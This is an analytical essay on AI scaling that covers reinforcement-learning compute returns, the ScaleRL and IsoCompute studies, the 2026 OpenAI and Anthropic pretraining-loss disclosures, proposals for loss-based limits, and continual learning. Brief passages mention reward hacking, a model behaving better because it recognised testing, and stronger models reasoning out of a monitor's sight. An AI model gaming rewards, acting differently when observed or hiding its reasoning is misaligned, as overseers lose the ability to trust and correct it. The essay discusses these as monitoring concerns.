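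These are upper limits on what a model could learn, and Ord warns against reading too much into them. Much of the information in web text is useless, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment, whereas success at a task is nearly always relevant to that task. Developers can also give richer feedback, such as partial credit, but *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) points out that a second model that grades intermediate steps uses inference compute too.

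The information gap also can't explain the shallow line on its own. If every bit took 30,000 times as much compute as in pretraining, the whole curve would move to the right on a logarithmic chart, but each further tenfold increase in compute would still produce the same gain. The line becomes shallower only if each unit of compute yields less and less information as training goes on.

Longer attempts could reduce the return on compute. If the length of an attempt grows in proportion to the number of attempts so far, total compute grows with the square of that number, so 100 times the compute allows only 10 times as many attempts. If scores also rise with the logarithm of the number of attempts, each tenfold increase in compute raises scores by half as much as it would if attempts stayed the same length. R1-Zero's answers grew much longer during training, so part of the poor return may come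 from longer reasoning, which developers can control.

Ord suspects that the main drawback of such a narrow signal is that reinforcement learning improves the skills developers train and little else. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found a less regular pattern when they trained two open models, Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one got better and the other got worse, so their gains in mathematics did not reliably predict how they would do elsewhere.

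The trained Qwen model also used fewer approaches per question, an average of 2.66 compared with 3.24 before training. In most cases, especially in mathematics, training raised the chance of solving a problem on the first try but lowered the share of problems solved at least once in 1,024 tries. On BoxNet, a task the base model rarely solved, training raised both first-try success, from 3.8% to 9.9%, and success within 1,024 tries, from 34% to 51%. So reinforcement learning sometimes extends what a model can do, rather than only making it more consistent.

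### ScaleRL and the S-shaped curve

Khatri and colleagues, most of whom worked at Meta, wanted a formula that could predict the result of a long run from its early stages. A success rate can't exceed 100%, so they chose an S-shaped curve:

score = start + (ceiling − start) / (1 + (midpoint / compute)^exponent)

- The *ceiling* is the score that the run would approach with unlimited compute, for a fixed model and a fixed set of problems.
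- The *midpoint* is the compute at which the run has made half of its total gain.
- The *efficiency exponent* sets how steeply the score rises around the midpoint. With an exponent of 1, going from 20% to 80% of the total gain takes 16 times the compute. With an exponent of 2, it takes four times.

Most of the experiments used a model with 8 billion parameters and about 53,000 mathematics problems. The researchers held back 1,000 problems, and after every 100 updates they measured the model's average success rate over 16 attempts at each. They tested individual design choices in runs of about 4,000 GPU-hours and combined the best into a recipe called ScaleRL. They then reversed one choice at a time in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours to check that each still helped.

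They also compared ScaleRL with their own versions of four published recipes:

| Recipe | Update rule | Writing attempts and updating the model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek | GRPO | In turns |
| Qwen 2.5 | DAPO | In turns |
| Magistral | Similar to DAPO | At the same time |
| MiniMax-M1 | CISPO | In turns |
| ScaleRL | CISPO | At the same time |

GRPO, the method behind R1-Zero, limits how far one update can change a token's probability. DAPO loosens the limit for tokens that are becoming more likely, and CISPO instead caps the weight of each token in the update. ScaleRL had the highest ceiling of the five recipes tested, at 61%. The DeepSeek recipe became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours, because too many attempts ran into the length limit before reaching an answer. The test used one small model, and the original developers might have tuned their recipes better.

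The software that wrote the attempts and the software that updated the model calculated slightly different probabilities for the same token. Using a more precise number format in the model's final layer reduced this mismatch and raised the ceiling of an early version of the recipe from 52% to 61%. Many other choices, such as how to average the errors, mainly affected how fast the model approached its ceiling.

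### The run of 100,000 GPU-hours

For their largest test, Khatri and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter model for 100,000 GPU-hours, about as many as DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, though DeepSeek used older chips. They fitted the S-curve to the first half of the run, excluding the first 1,500 hours, and it predicted a ceiling of 64.5%. Fitting the curve to the whole run gave 65.5%. A power law, the usual formula for pretraining, predicted a ceiling of 100% when fitted to the same first half.

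The forecast was accurate but fairly easy, because it covered a stretch where the fitted curve was nearly flat. By that curve, the model had made 93% of its total gain after 50,000 hours and 98% after 100,000. The forecast was also based on earlier results from the same run, not on the smaller runs, which were useful mainly for choosing the recipe. The standard version's ceiling of 61% would have been about 4 points too low for the large run, because the large run also used larger batches.

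The curve shows a different pattern of returns from Ord's. Going from 20% to 80% of the total gain took only about a fivefold increase in compute, from roughly 4,800 to 25,000 GPU-hours. The remaining 75,000 hours brought less than a fifth of the gain. Performance in this experiment rose quickly and then leveled off, whereas OpenAI's line stayed fairly straight over a 10,000-fold increase in compute. OpenAI may have added harder problems or allowed longer answers along the way, which would have kept raising the limit on performance, but it hasn't published enough detail to tell.

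### When the early leader loses

A recipe with a low ceiling can look better in a short test. For example, suppose two hypothetical recipes both start at a score of 20% and have an efficiency exponent of 1. Recipe A has a ceiling of 50% and a midpoint of 1,000 GPU-hours, while Recipe B has a ceiling of 70% but a midpoint of 6,000 GPU-hours.

| GPU-hours | Recipe A | Recipe B |
| --- | --- | --- |
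| 1,000 | 35.0% | 27.1% |
| 4,000 | 44.0% | 40.0% |
| 6,500 | 46.0% | 46.0% |
| 16,000 | 48.2% | 56.4% |
| 100,000 | 49.7% | 67.2% |

A team that compared the recipes at 4,000 GPU-hours would choose A, but at 100,000 it would be 17 points worse off than if it had chosen differently. Doubling the GPU-hours from there would hardly help, because A can't exceed 50% with any amount of compute. If the team planned to use only 4,000 GPU-hours, though, A would be the right choice.

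Khatri and colleagues found real changes of rank like this one. These are some of their fitted values:

| Version | Midpoint (GPU-hours) | Ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard ScaleRL | 2,542 | 61.0% |
| Larger batches | 10,909 | 64.5% |
| Longer answers | 11,272 | 64.5% |
| Larger model (Llama 4 Scout) | 4,242 | 71.0% |

Larger batches and longer answers slowed early progress but led to better final results. The differences are probably real, since the performance ceiling varied by only about 1.5 points across repeats of the same run. The researchers recommend raising the ceiling first and improving efficiency afterwards, because more compute can make up for inefficiency but not for a low ceiling.

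The larger model, Scout, gained the most and overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. Better pretraining seems to help in a similar way. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) describes chess models trained first on human play and then with reinforcement learning. Longer pretraining consistently increased the share of problems they could solve at least once in many tries. So if reasoning training stalls, the base model may be the cause rather than the training method.

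Fitting a curve can reveal a low ceiling early, but only once the score has started to level off. In the example, Recipe B is still far from its midpoint at 1,000 hours, so many different ceilings would fit the data about equally well.

### Dividing the compute among problems, attempts and updates

A developer also has to decide how to spend a given amount of reinforcement learning compute. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, measured compute by the total number of attempts:

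C = problems per update × attempts per problem × number of updates

A developer with a budget of 1,024,000 attempts and 32 problems per update could make 8 attempts at each problem and 4,000 updates, or 64 attempts at each problem and 500 updates. More attempts make a rare success easier to find. If a model solves a problem 3% of the time, 8 attempts include at least one success 22% of the time, and 64 attempts do so 86% of the time. But each update with 64 attempts per problem uses eight times as much of the budget.

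Cheng, Xie and colleagues tested such trade-offs on three open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, using about 120,000 GPU-hours. The best number of attempts per problem rose with the compute budget and then levelled off. Runs with few attempts improved quickly but stopped improving early, so here too the runs that did best on a small budget fell behind on a large one. On easy problems, which the base model solved in 30% to 60% of its attempts, the best number reached 512, and increasing it further, up to 2,048, didn't help.

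On hard problems, which the base model solved at most one time in 16, the best number of attempts per problem levelled off sooner, and 512 attempts gave worse results. Much of the extra compute went to problems that the model never solved, and those give GRPO nothing to reinforce. The model did better with fewer attempts and more updates on the problems it could solve.

On easy problems, extra attempts mostly helped the model get the same problem right every time, while on hard ones they helped it solve new problems. They also made progress more even across problems. When a model trains on many problems at once, an update that helps with one can undo progress on another, and runs with few attempts left more problems unsolved.

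In the ScaleRL study, Khatri and colleagues found that the number of attempts per problem made almost no difference, which seems to conflict with the results of Cheng, Xie and colleagues. But Khatri's team tried only 8 to 32 attempts per problem, a much narrower range, and kept the total number of attempts per update fixed. They noted that larger batches might show a clearer effect.

The supply of problems also limits how much compute is useful. With 6,000 easy problems, performance kept improving up to 512 attempts per problem, but with 500 it peaked at 256, and beyond that the model overfitted to its training problems. A developer who adds compute without collecting more problems will therefore reach the limit sooner.

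### Replies to Ord

Critics of Ord's conclusions mostly accept that reasoning models gain a lot from writing longer answers. They disagree about how long the extra cost lasts, how to measure it, and whether OpenAI's charts are typical.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) argues that developers can use distillation to give smaller, cheaper models the benefits of long thinking. Models can also learn to reason more briefly, as Claude did between Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4.

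In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months, a rate of about fivefold a year. Across tasks, Epoch AI estimates that costs fall very roughly five- to tenfold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $50,000 today would cost $5,000 to $10,000 next year.

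This reply weakens the claim that high inference costs are permanent, but not the claim that new abilities are expensive when they first appear. Epoch AI also notes that distilled models tend to be more brittle and that benchmarks may overstate their abilities. The real fall in cost could therefore be slower than it appears.

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* raises a different objection, that higher inference spending may simply reflect larger tasks. Suppose a person charges $100 an hour and a model does a one-hour task for $5. If its successor does a ten-hour task for $50, spending per task has risen tenfold, but the model still costs 5% of what the person would. If the successor instead spends $50 on the one-hour task, it costs half as much as the person, and spending can only double before the two cost the same.

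In the Redwood Research post, Ryan Greenblatt suspects that most progress in 2025 was sustainable, meaning that costs rose no faster than the size of the tasks. He thinks winning gold at the mathematical olympiad was probably a partial exception. However, he illustrated the argument with invented data, which can't settle the matter. Testing it would require measuring whether inference costs are growing faster than the length of the tasks that models can complete.

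The third weakness is that Ord's slopes come from a few points on charts of OpenAI models, mostly for one mathematics competition, and one version of the o1 chart had no numbers on its compute axis. Epoch AI points out that ScaleRL's curve is more than twice as steep as GRPO's. If a better recipe doubled the slope of OpenAI's training line, a tenfold increase in training compute would add about 33 points, slightly more than the 30 from the same increase in inference compute, and the 10,000-to-100 gap would disappear. But ScaleRL used far less compute than o3, and its curve levelled off after the steep climb.

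More inference can't always replace training either. According to MIRI, scores stop improving after a certain number of tokens, and models with more training compute score higher at any inference budget. Ord's exchange rate therefore applies at best to the middle of the curve, where both kinds of compute still help. Developers have to improve the model to raise the point at which longer thinking stops helping.

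*Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* accepts most of Ord's analysis but argues that progress is unlikely to stall. Developers have already twice found new ways to use compute, first with reinforcement learning and then with longer thinking, and the essay suggests that distillation or synthetic data could be next. This is a reasonable argument against ruling out another new method, but it gives no reason to expect one soon. Progress on Epoch AI's capabilities index had not slowed by mid-2026, which is compatible with Ord's view of reinforcement learning compute if better data, recipes and pretraining made up the difference.

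### The evidence for refining before scaling

The case for refinement depends on a new method's early recipe being poor and on some of its faults appearing only at larger scale. ScaleRL supports both. The team's starting recipe broke down after about 3,500 GPU-hours, so a shorter test would have missed the fault. The higher-precision final layer made little difference to the finished recipe on the small model but helped the larger one, Scout. A team that dropped the layer after testing only the small model would have lost performance when it scaled up.

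Ord's figures support the premise that scaling up a new method takes little additional compute at first. The strongest reason for caution comes later, when a training recipe whose performance plateaus at a low level could waste most of a very large budget.

Experiments use a large share of the compute, as expected. Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours in total, four times as many as their largest run used. But no single comparison needed more than a sixth of that run's compute, so developers can do much of the refinement at moderate scale.

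The evidence only partly supports the premise that a better recipe helps in every later run. ScaleRL worked on a larger model and on a mixture of mathematics and programming. But Cheng, Xie and colleagues found that two penalties that kept training stable on easy problems made it unstable on hard ones. They also found that the best number of attempts varied with the model and the problems. Cheng, Huang and colleagues found that the accuracy of fitted curves depended on the training mixture and the subject tested. A developer who moves to new tasks may therefore have to repeat some of the work.

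Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, tested predictions over a wider range, though with small networks that play video games. They found the best training settings at up to 10^16 FLOP and used them to predict the best settings for ten times as much compute. In the game Starpilot, the predicted settings scored 32.0 and the best ones they found scored 32.3. In Craftax, the scores were 63.5 and 64.8. They then used their formulas to plan a run of 10^19 FLOP, which set a record of 54.0% on the Craftax benchmark.

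Average game scores were too irregular to extrapolate, so Zheng and colleagues ranked the trained networks against each other with Elo ratings, as in chess. Even with these ratings, the best network size in Craftax didn't grow steadily with compute. They connect this to a known problem in which learning one skill interferes with learning others, and they argue that developers shouldn't expect scaling formulas to work for every task.

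All of these experiments were much smaller than the training runs of leading models. By the estimates given earlier, GPT-6 Astra's training, including pretraining, would have taken more than 2,000 times as many GPU-hours as the largest ScaleRL run, on similar chips. Developers usually keep training curves from runs of that size confidential, so outsiders can't check whether the same formulas hold at that scale.

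## Pretraining at OpenAI and Anthropic from 2022 to 2026: slow years, then fast progress

Leading developers keep their pretraining results almost as secret as their reinforcement learning curves, but two of them published some late in 2026. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5, measured on a sample of OpenAI's own code. On 4 December, Jared Kaplan replied with the losses of Anthropic's models since Claude 1, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan's 2020 scaling laws had encouraged developers to build models too large for their data.

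### OpenAI's losses

OpenAI's post gives the losses of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The other figures in this table come from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report that also lists scores on the AECI, Anthropic's internal capabilities index.

| Model | Date | Log-perplexity | AECI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 0.99 | – |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 0.91 | – |
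| GPT-4o | May 2024 | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | December 2024 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Internal model | November 2026 | 0.732 | – |

GPT-3.5 typically assigned a probability of about 37% to the correct next token, compared with about 40% for GPT-4 and 47% for GPT-6.2 Astra. These probabilities are *e* raised to the power of minus each model's loss.

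*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two joined straight lines to OpenAI's figures, leaving out the internal model. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. 机器之心 gives METR's range for the speed-up as four to ten times. At the earlier rate, getting from o3's loss to GPT-6.2 Astra's would have taken more than six years. An ordinary scaling law predicts a gradual slowdown instead.

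GPT-4.5 had roughly ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute, and its loss was 0.034 lower, so the flat stretch before 2026 doesn't mean that pretraining had stopped working. But GPT-4.5 was too expensive to keep offering to developers, and OpenAI went back to smaller models. Mowshowitz reads the chart as showing that GPT-5.5 returned to about GPT-4.5's level in 2026.

Loss probably stayed flat partly because OpenAI reused base models. o1 has the same loss as GPT-4o, most likely because OpenAI trained both from the same base model. Loss can also stay flat while the training recipe improves. GPT-4o predicted text about as well as GPT-4 but was far cheaper to run, so OpenAI had used its improvements to cut costs rather than to lower loss.

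OpenAI also couldn't have kept making its models a hundred times larger every two years. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that this would require a company's computing capacity to grow tenfold a year, which he considers unrealistic. A hundredfold increase every three years might be feasible, but would still require fivefold annual growth. In the meantime, reasoning training offered gains for less computing power.

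### Anthropic's losses

Anthropic's losses also come from 机器之心. They are on a different scale from OpenAI's, so only the shapes of the two records can be compared. The article dates Fable 5.2's release to September, but Anthropic announced the model on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

| Model | Date | Loss | AECI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 | – |
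| Claude 3 Opus | early 2024 | 0.295 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | October 2024 | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 | – |
| Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
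| Internal model | August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Internal model | September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Internal model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Among released models, this curve steepens only modestly, although 机器之心 describes it as turning sharply downwards in 2026. From Claude 1 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, loss fell by 0.018 a year. Over the next 21 months, to Fable 5.2, it fell by 0.024 a year, a third faster. The list has a 14-month gap before Mythos Preview, so there could have been a short, steep fall that it doesn't show.

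Anthropic's internal models give stronger evidence of a speedup. Its staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview in February 2026. If that version had the same loss as the released one, Anthropic's best internal loss fell by 0.025 in about nine months, roughly twice the early rate. Anthropic therefore seems to have sped up too, but by much less than sevenfold.

Fable 5 launched at 40% of Mythos Preview's price but has the same loss, so Anthropic didn't cut the price by accepting a worse base model.

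### Capability rose while loss stood still

The three Sonnet models have nearly the same loss, yet the last scores 10.5 points higher on the AECI than the first. Nearly all of this gain must have come from post-training and longer reasoning at inference, as with OpenAI's gains from GPT-4o to o3. GPT-4.5 had much better pretraining than o3 but scores 12 points lower.

At OpenAI, the two paradigms drove progress at different times. Between GPT-4o and o3, when pretraining was almost flat, AECI scores rose by about 24 points a year. Between o3 and GPT-6.2 Astra they rose by about 17 points a year, even though pretraining was improving quickly for part of that time. The first period includes the one-off jump from introducing reasoning, so the comparison is a little unfair to the second. Still, the year of very fast progress in the first period was not visible in the loss. The later speedup in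 pretraining was hardly noticeable in the index, and according to 机器之心, METR also found no acceleration in the ECI to match the one in OpenAI's loss.

Reasoning training may have reached full scale at different times at OpenAI and Anthropic. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of short LessWrong posts begun in 2024, points out that the best ECI score began to rise about twice as fast in 2024 only because OpenAI's models began improving faster. Anthropic's models had a similar speed-up in late 2025. Many people attributed the first speed-up to reasoning training and the second to AI agents helping with research. nostalgebraist suggests that the second may also have come from large-scale reasoning training, which would have reached Anthropic later.

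Anthropic's losses are compatible with this idea. They fell about as fast between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Mythos Preview as between Claude 1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so there is no sign of a matching acceleration in pretraining. But we can't determine from the losses whether reinforcement learning improved because Anthropic put more compute into it or because AI agents helped design it.

A given fall in loss also doesn't seem to produce a fixed gain in capability. GPT-4.5's loss was 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's, and its AECI was 10 points higher. From o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra, loss fell five times as much and post-training presumably also improved, yet the AECI rose by only 27 points. So far, the AECI shows no sign of the larger leaps that Pachocki expects as loss nears its floor.

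The index may not capture every improvement, though. Pachocki writes in OpenAI's post that the company had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year, and that groundbreaking results began once it upgraded to a model with a loss of about 0.76. A benchmark average may barely reflect such a change. But Mowshowitz notes that much else was improving at the same time, so the lower loss may not have caused the results.

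### Refinement or larger runs

OpenAI attributes the 2026 drop mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and to a lesser extent to automation. It also says that AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models. This explanation doesn't separate the effect of better training methods from that of larger training runs.

A rough calculation suggests that extra compute explains at most about a quarter of the 0.115 fall in loss from GPT-4.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra. Going from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 took about ten times the compute and lowered the loss by 0.034. By the estimates given earlier, GPT-6 Astra used between 1.4 and about 8 times as much compute as GPT-4.5. If GPT-6.2 Astra falls in the same range, and each tenfold increase still lowers the loss by 0.034, the extra compute lowered the loss by at most 0.031. At the low end of the range, it explains only about 4%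 of the fall.

The calculation depends heavily on GPT-4.5. If its training was inefficient and a tenfold increase in compute is normally worth twice as much, extra compute could explain about half of the fall. But some of GPT-4.5's improvement over GPT-4 must have come from two years of better methods, which would make scale worth less than 0.034.

Taken at face value, the first version of the calculation implies that, without a better recipe, the part of the fall in loss that scale can't explain would have needed about 300 times more compute. Over 21 months, that is a gain of roughly 26-fold a year, well above the sixfold or tenfold of the better-known estimates. Either OpenAI's researchers made unusually fast progress in this period, or loss on this test overstates how much the models improved in general.

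For Anthropic, the evidence for refinement is the size of its training runs. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进* reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who also worked on the 2020 scaling laws, said most Claude models released in 2026 took under 10^26 operations to train. These included some that advanced the frontier, and some took considerably less. Epoch AI's chip estimates for GPT-4.5 imply between 1 and 5 × 10^26 operations at ordinary efficiency. So Anthropic trained frontier models in 2026 with less compute than OpenAI had used for GPT-4.5, whose AECI is at least 30 points below that of any 2026 Claude model in the table with a published score.

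Kaplan concludes that algorithmic progress has accounted for most of the growth in capability. According to 机器之心, he even thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 operations in one training run.

However, Anthropic said "most" in its disclosure and didn't name the models. In a LessWrong reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Vladimir Nesov points out that Mythos, Fable and probably Opus 5.5 could all have used more compute. If they did, the disclosure doesn't cover the models with the lowest losses. Nesov guesses about 3 × 10^26 for Fable 5. He also suspects that both companies keep training existing base models on more text, and that Fable 5.2 is a longer-trained Fable 5. If so, part of the recent decline in loss came from adding compute to an old run, although Nesov also suspects that new methods made Opus 5.5's training about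 three times as efficient.

The total for a single run also leaves out much of what made the run possible, such as training any larger model used for distillation. McCandlish's figure covers post-training but not the experiments used to develop the recipe. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need so much for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

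Refinement therefore seems to explain more of the 2026 improvement than larger final runs do, but only a few companies could afford refinement on that scale. This fits the case for improving a recipe before scaling it, but not the idea that refinement is a cheap alternative to scaling. It would be much easier to tell how much each contributed if either company published the training compute and loss of each model.

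### Doubts about the measurement

Mowshowitz reports that Toby Ord, the philosopher who estimated how reinforcement learning scales, worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it is possible, and notes that OpenAI admits its test set is small. A small test set probably couldn't produce the pattern by itself. Every model is tested on the same text, so an unusually easy or hard sample shifts all the losses together, and random error would have to make one new model after another look better than it is.

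The choice of text is a more serious problem. OpenAI tests its models on its own codebase, and it warns that predicting code is a poor measure of GPT-2 and GPT-3, which had seen little code in training. A milder form of the same effect could be present in 2026. If OpenAI had increased the share of code in its training data, loss on code would have fallen faster than loss on ordinary text. If its own models wrote some of the test code, newer models trained on similar output would also predict that code more easily. Either effect would help explain the implausibly large efficiency gain above, and why capability scores didn't accelerate to match.

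Microsoft's result is some evidence against a fault specific to OpenAI. According to a statement quoted by Mowshowitz, Microsoft's MAI-2 Base model has a loss of 0.819 on OpenAI's test set, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model and far below that of GPT-4.5. Microsoft is unlikely to have trained on OpenAI's private code, but it could easily have moved towards more code in general, as many developers have. Its result is therefore stronger evidence against a leak than against a shift in the data.

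OpenAI also changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the published losses may not correct for this. The new tokenizer has a larger vocabulary, so each token tends to cover more text and is harder to predict. If tokens became 3% longer, the loss per token would rise by about 0.027 with no change in model quality. GPT-4o would then have improved on GPT-4 by more than the published losses show, and progress in the slow years would look faster. The change came too early to explain the drop in 2026.

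Comparing the two companies is even harder. Claude 1's loss of 0.313 is less than half that of GPT-6.2 Astra, a vastly better model. Different units alone could explain a gap this large, since a loss of 0.904 per token is about 0.23 per character if a token averages four characters. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) notes that the companies also use different test data. Even the AECI scores aren't strictly comparable, because Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configurations and OpenAI's in their public ones.

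### Loss as a speed limit

Pachocki published OpenAI's losses to support a proposal. In OpenAI's post, he asks developers to agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross each one until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. One milestone would be developing a successor to reading a model's chain of thought for signs of misbehaviour.

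Loss is practical for this purpose because it reduces general ability to one number, doesn't max out as benchmarks do, and can be measured before reinforcement learning begins. Pachocki expects more transformative abilities to appear at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, but says he doesn't know what they will be. OpenAI's internal model has a loss of 0.732, and at the recent rate OpenAI would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months. PYMNTS points out that he didn't set a first limit or a date.

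Kaplan accepts that loss is an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. One is that loss misses the gains from reinforcement learning, so a cap on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped the more capable o3. This objection is decisive against a limit based on loss alone, but weaker against Pachocki's proposal, which includes other measurements and concedes that loss misses advances outside pretraining.

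A limit would also give developers a reason to make their loss look worse. As 机器之心 explains the argument, they could change how the learning rate declines at the end of pretraining, or add a second training objective, without harming the finished model. Customers never see the loss, so developers would lose almost nothing by doing this. To make a model look worse on a capabilities index, they would have to sell a worse product or lie about the scores, and auditors could catch that lie more easily.

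The third drawback is that a cap on pretraining could push developers towards smaller base models with much heavier reinforcement learning. Kaplan thinks this could be more dangerous, because intense optimisation magnifies any flaw in the rewards, and Anthropic has thousands of training environments that could contain one. Anthropic's larger models also behaved better in its automated tests, with misalignment scores (lower is better) of 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2.

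This evidence is weak because Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested and may have behaved better for that reason. Stronger base models also carry a risk, since they can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. IT之家 reports that Kaplan concedes this but expects the AI systems that monitor other models to grow stronger too.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act already use a compute threshold of 10^26 operations. Anthropic says most of its 2026 models fall below it, and since June has asked for a threshold of 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because he believes Anthropic's training is more efficient.

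Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add a capabilities index, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also wants outside evaluators to work inside the companies, with access to unreleased models. His proposal would catch a model like o3, which a limit on loss would miss. But developers can't measure a capabilities index properly until after post-training, and by then the model that the limit was meant to prevent already exists.

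## Continual learning and how fast the next paradigm could scale

Pretraining and reasoning training both end before customers start using a model. A released model can adapt to a correction within one conversation, but it begins the next with the same parameters. *Continual learning* means improving from experience while working, as a new employee does. According to TBPN Digest's interview summary *Dwarkesh Patel* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel considers this, rather than raw intelligence, the real bottleneck to human-level AI. Continual learning is a useful test case because forecasters disagree about whether a first working version would become powerful within months or take many years.

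### Longer contexts, stored notes and changing weights

The simplest approach is to keep everything the model has seen in its *context*, the text it can draw on when it produces the next token. This doesn't change the model's parameters. According to Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic places such learning between human short-term and long-term learning.

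Suppose an office worker reads and writes the equivalent of 100,000 tokens a day. A context of 1 million tokens would be full after ten working days, and a 250-day working year would need 25 million. Long contexts take a lot of computation because ordinary attention compares each token with all the earlier ones. Patel argued in the 2025 interview that going from 2 million tokens to 1 billion was implausible without a new architecture. The context would be 500 times longer and need 250,000 times as many comparisons.

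One year in one job is a more modest target, but memory would still be a problem. If a model stores 70 kilobytes of intermediate results per token, 25 million tokens take up 1.75 terabytes per user. Some newer designs limit each token's attention to part of the context, which reduces computation, but the model can then miss something important.

Models can also write notes to themselves, which software then adds to later conversations. OpenAI added this kind of memory to ChatGPT in 2024, and Anthropic added it to Claude in 2025. Notes take few resources, and people can read and correct them. But a wrong note can mislead the model until someone deletes it, and much of what people learn at work is hard to write down. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, gives the example of a biologist who looks at slides and decides whether a dot is a macrophage (a kind of immune cell) or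 only resembles one. An AI researcher told her that a model could easily learn this with the right training. Patel replies that nobody will build a separate training process for each laboratory's way of preparing slides, and then another for the next small task.

Updating the parameters, or weights, comes closest to human long-term learning, but it has the most serious faults. Training on a new task changes parameters that older skills depend on. Researchers have known since the late 1980s that this can wipe out those skills, a problem called *catastrophic forgetting*. To reduce forgetting, developers can mix old examples into the new training, which takes more compute. They can also freeze the original parameters and train a small added set, called an adapter, but this limits how much the model can learn.

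Bad data is another danger. Microsoft took its Twitter chatbot Tay offline within a day in 2016, after users taught it to post racist messages. If a working agent treats every passed test as a success, it will also reinforce the reward hacking described earlier, and the developer may not be watching. Safety tests before release can't cover what a model learns afterwards.

Giving each user separate weights also removes the main saving in serving, which comes from many users sharing one copy. A model the size of DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters at one byte each, needs slightly more memory than a server with eight H100 chips has, so it takes two servers, which cost $32 an hour at $2 per chip-hour. If 300 people share them, each pays about 11 cents an hour, but someone with a private copy would pay the full $32. An adapter a thousandth of the model's size would take 0.67 gigabytes per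 user and leave the main parameters shared.

Learning also requires more compute. By the earlier rules of thumb, a model that learned from everything it wrote would use about four times as much per token as one that only wrote.

Customers can already change a model's weights in a limited way. OpenAI has offered fine-tuning to developers since 2021, but the customer has to prepare the examples and start the training, so the model isn't learning on the job by itself. Mowshowitz also raises the problem of the model resetting every two months. Anthropic released three versions of Fable between June and November 2026. Notes can move to a new version, but that version would have to relearn whatever a customer's old copy had stored in its weights.

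Patel relays a possible solution from the researcher Beren Millidge. Agents would learn in many different jobs, and the developer would periodically distil what they had learned into one shared model. Users would then need separate weights only briefly. But the developer would have to filter what the agents had learned, because one customer's errors or secrets could otherwise reach all the others.

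### The case for slow progress

In June 2025, Patel (2025) predicted that AI companies would release a broken early version of continual learning before anything that learned like a person, because they have an incentive to release innovations quickly. In December he said that companies would probably release something in 2026 that they called continual learning, and that human-level ability might take another 5 to 10 years.

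Patel compared progress on continual learning to progress on in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. GPT-3 showed this ability in 2020, and developers have been improving it since. GPT-3 could take in 2,048 tokens, and by 2025 the longest commercial contexts were about a thousand times longer, which is roughly fourfold growth a year. Patel still saw plenty of room to improve both context length and comprehension.

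Patel also cited AI companies' spending as evidence. They were buying large numbers of training environments that taught models to use web browsers or build financial models in Excel. He argued that this spending would be pointless if models could soon learn such skills on the job. He accepted that teaching common tools once makes sense, but thought most jobs depend on skills specific to one company.

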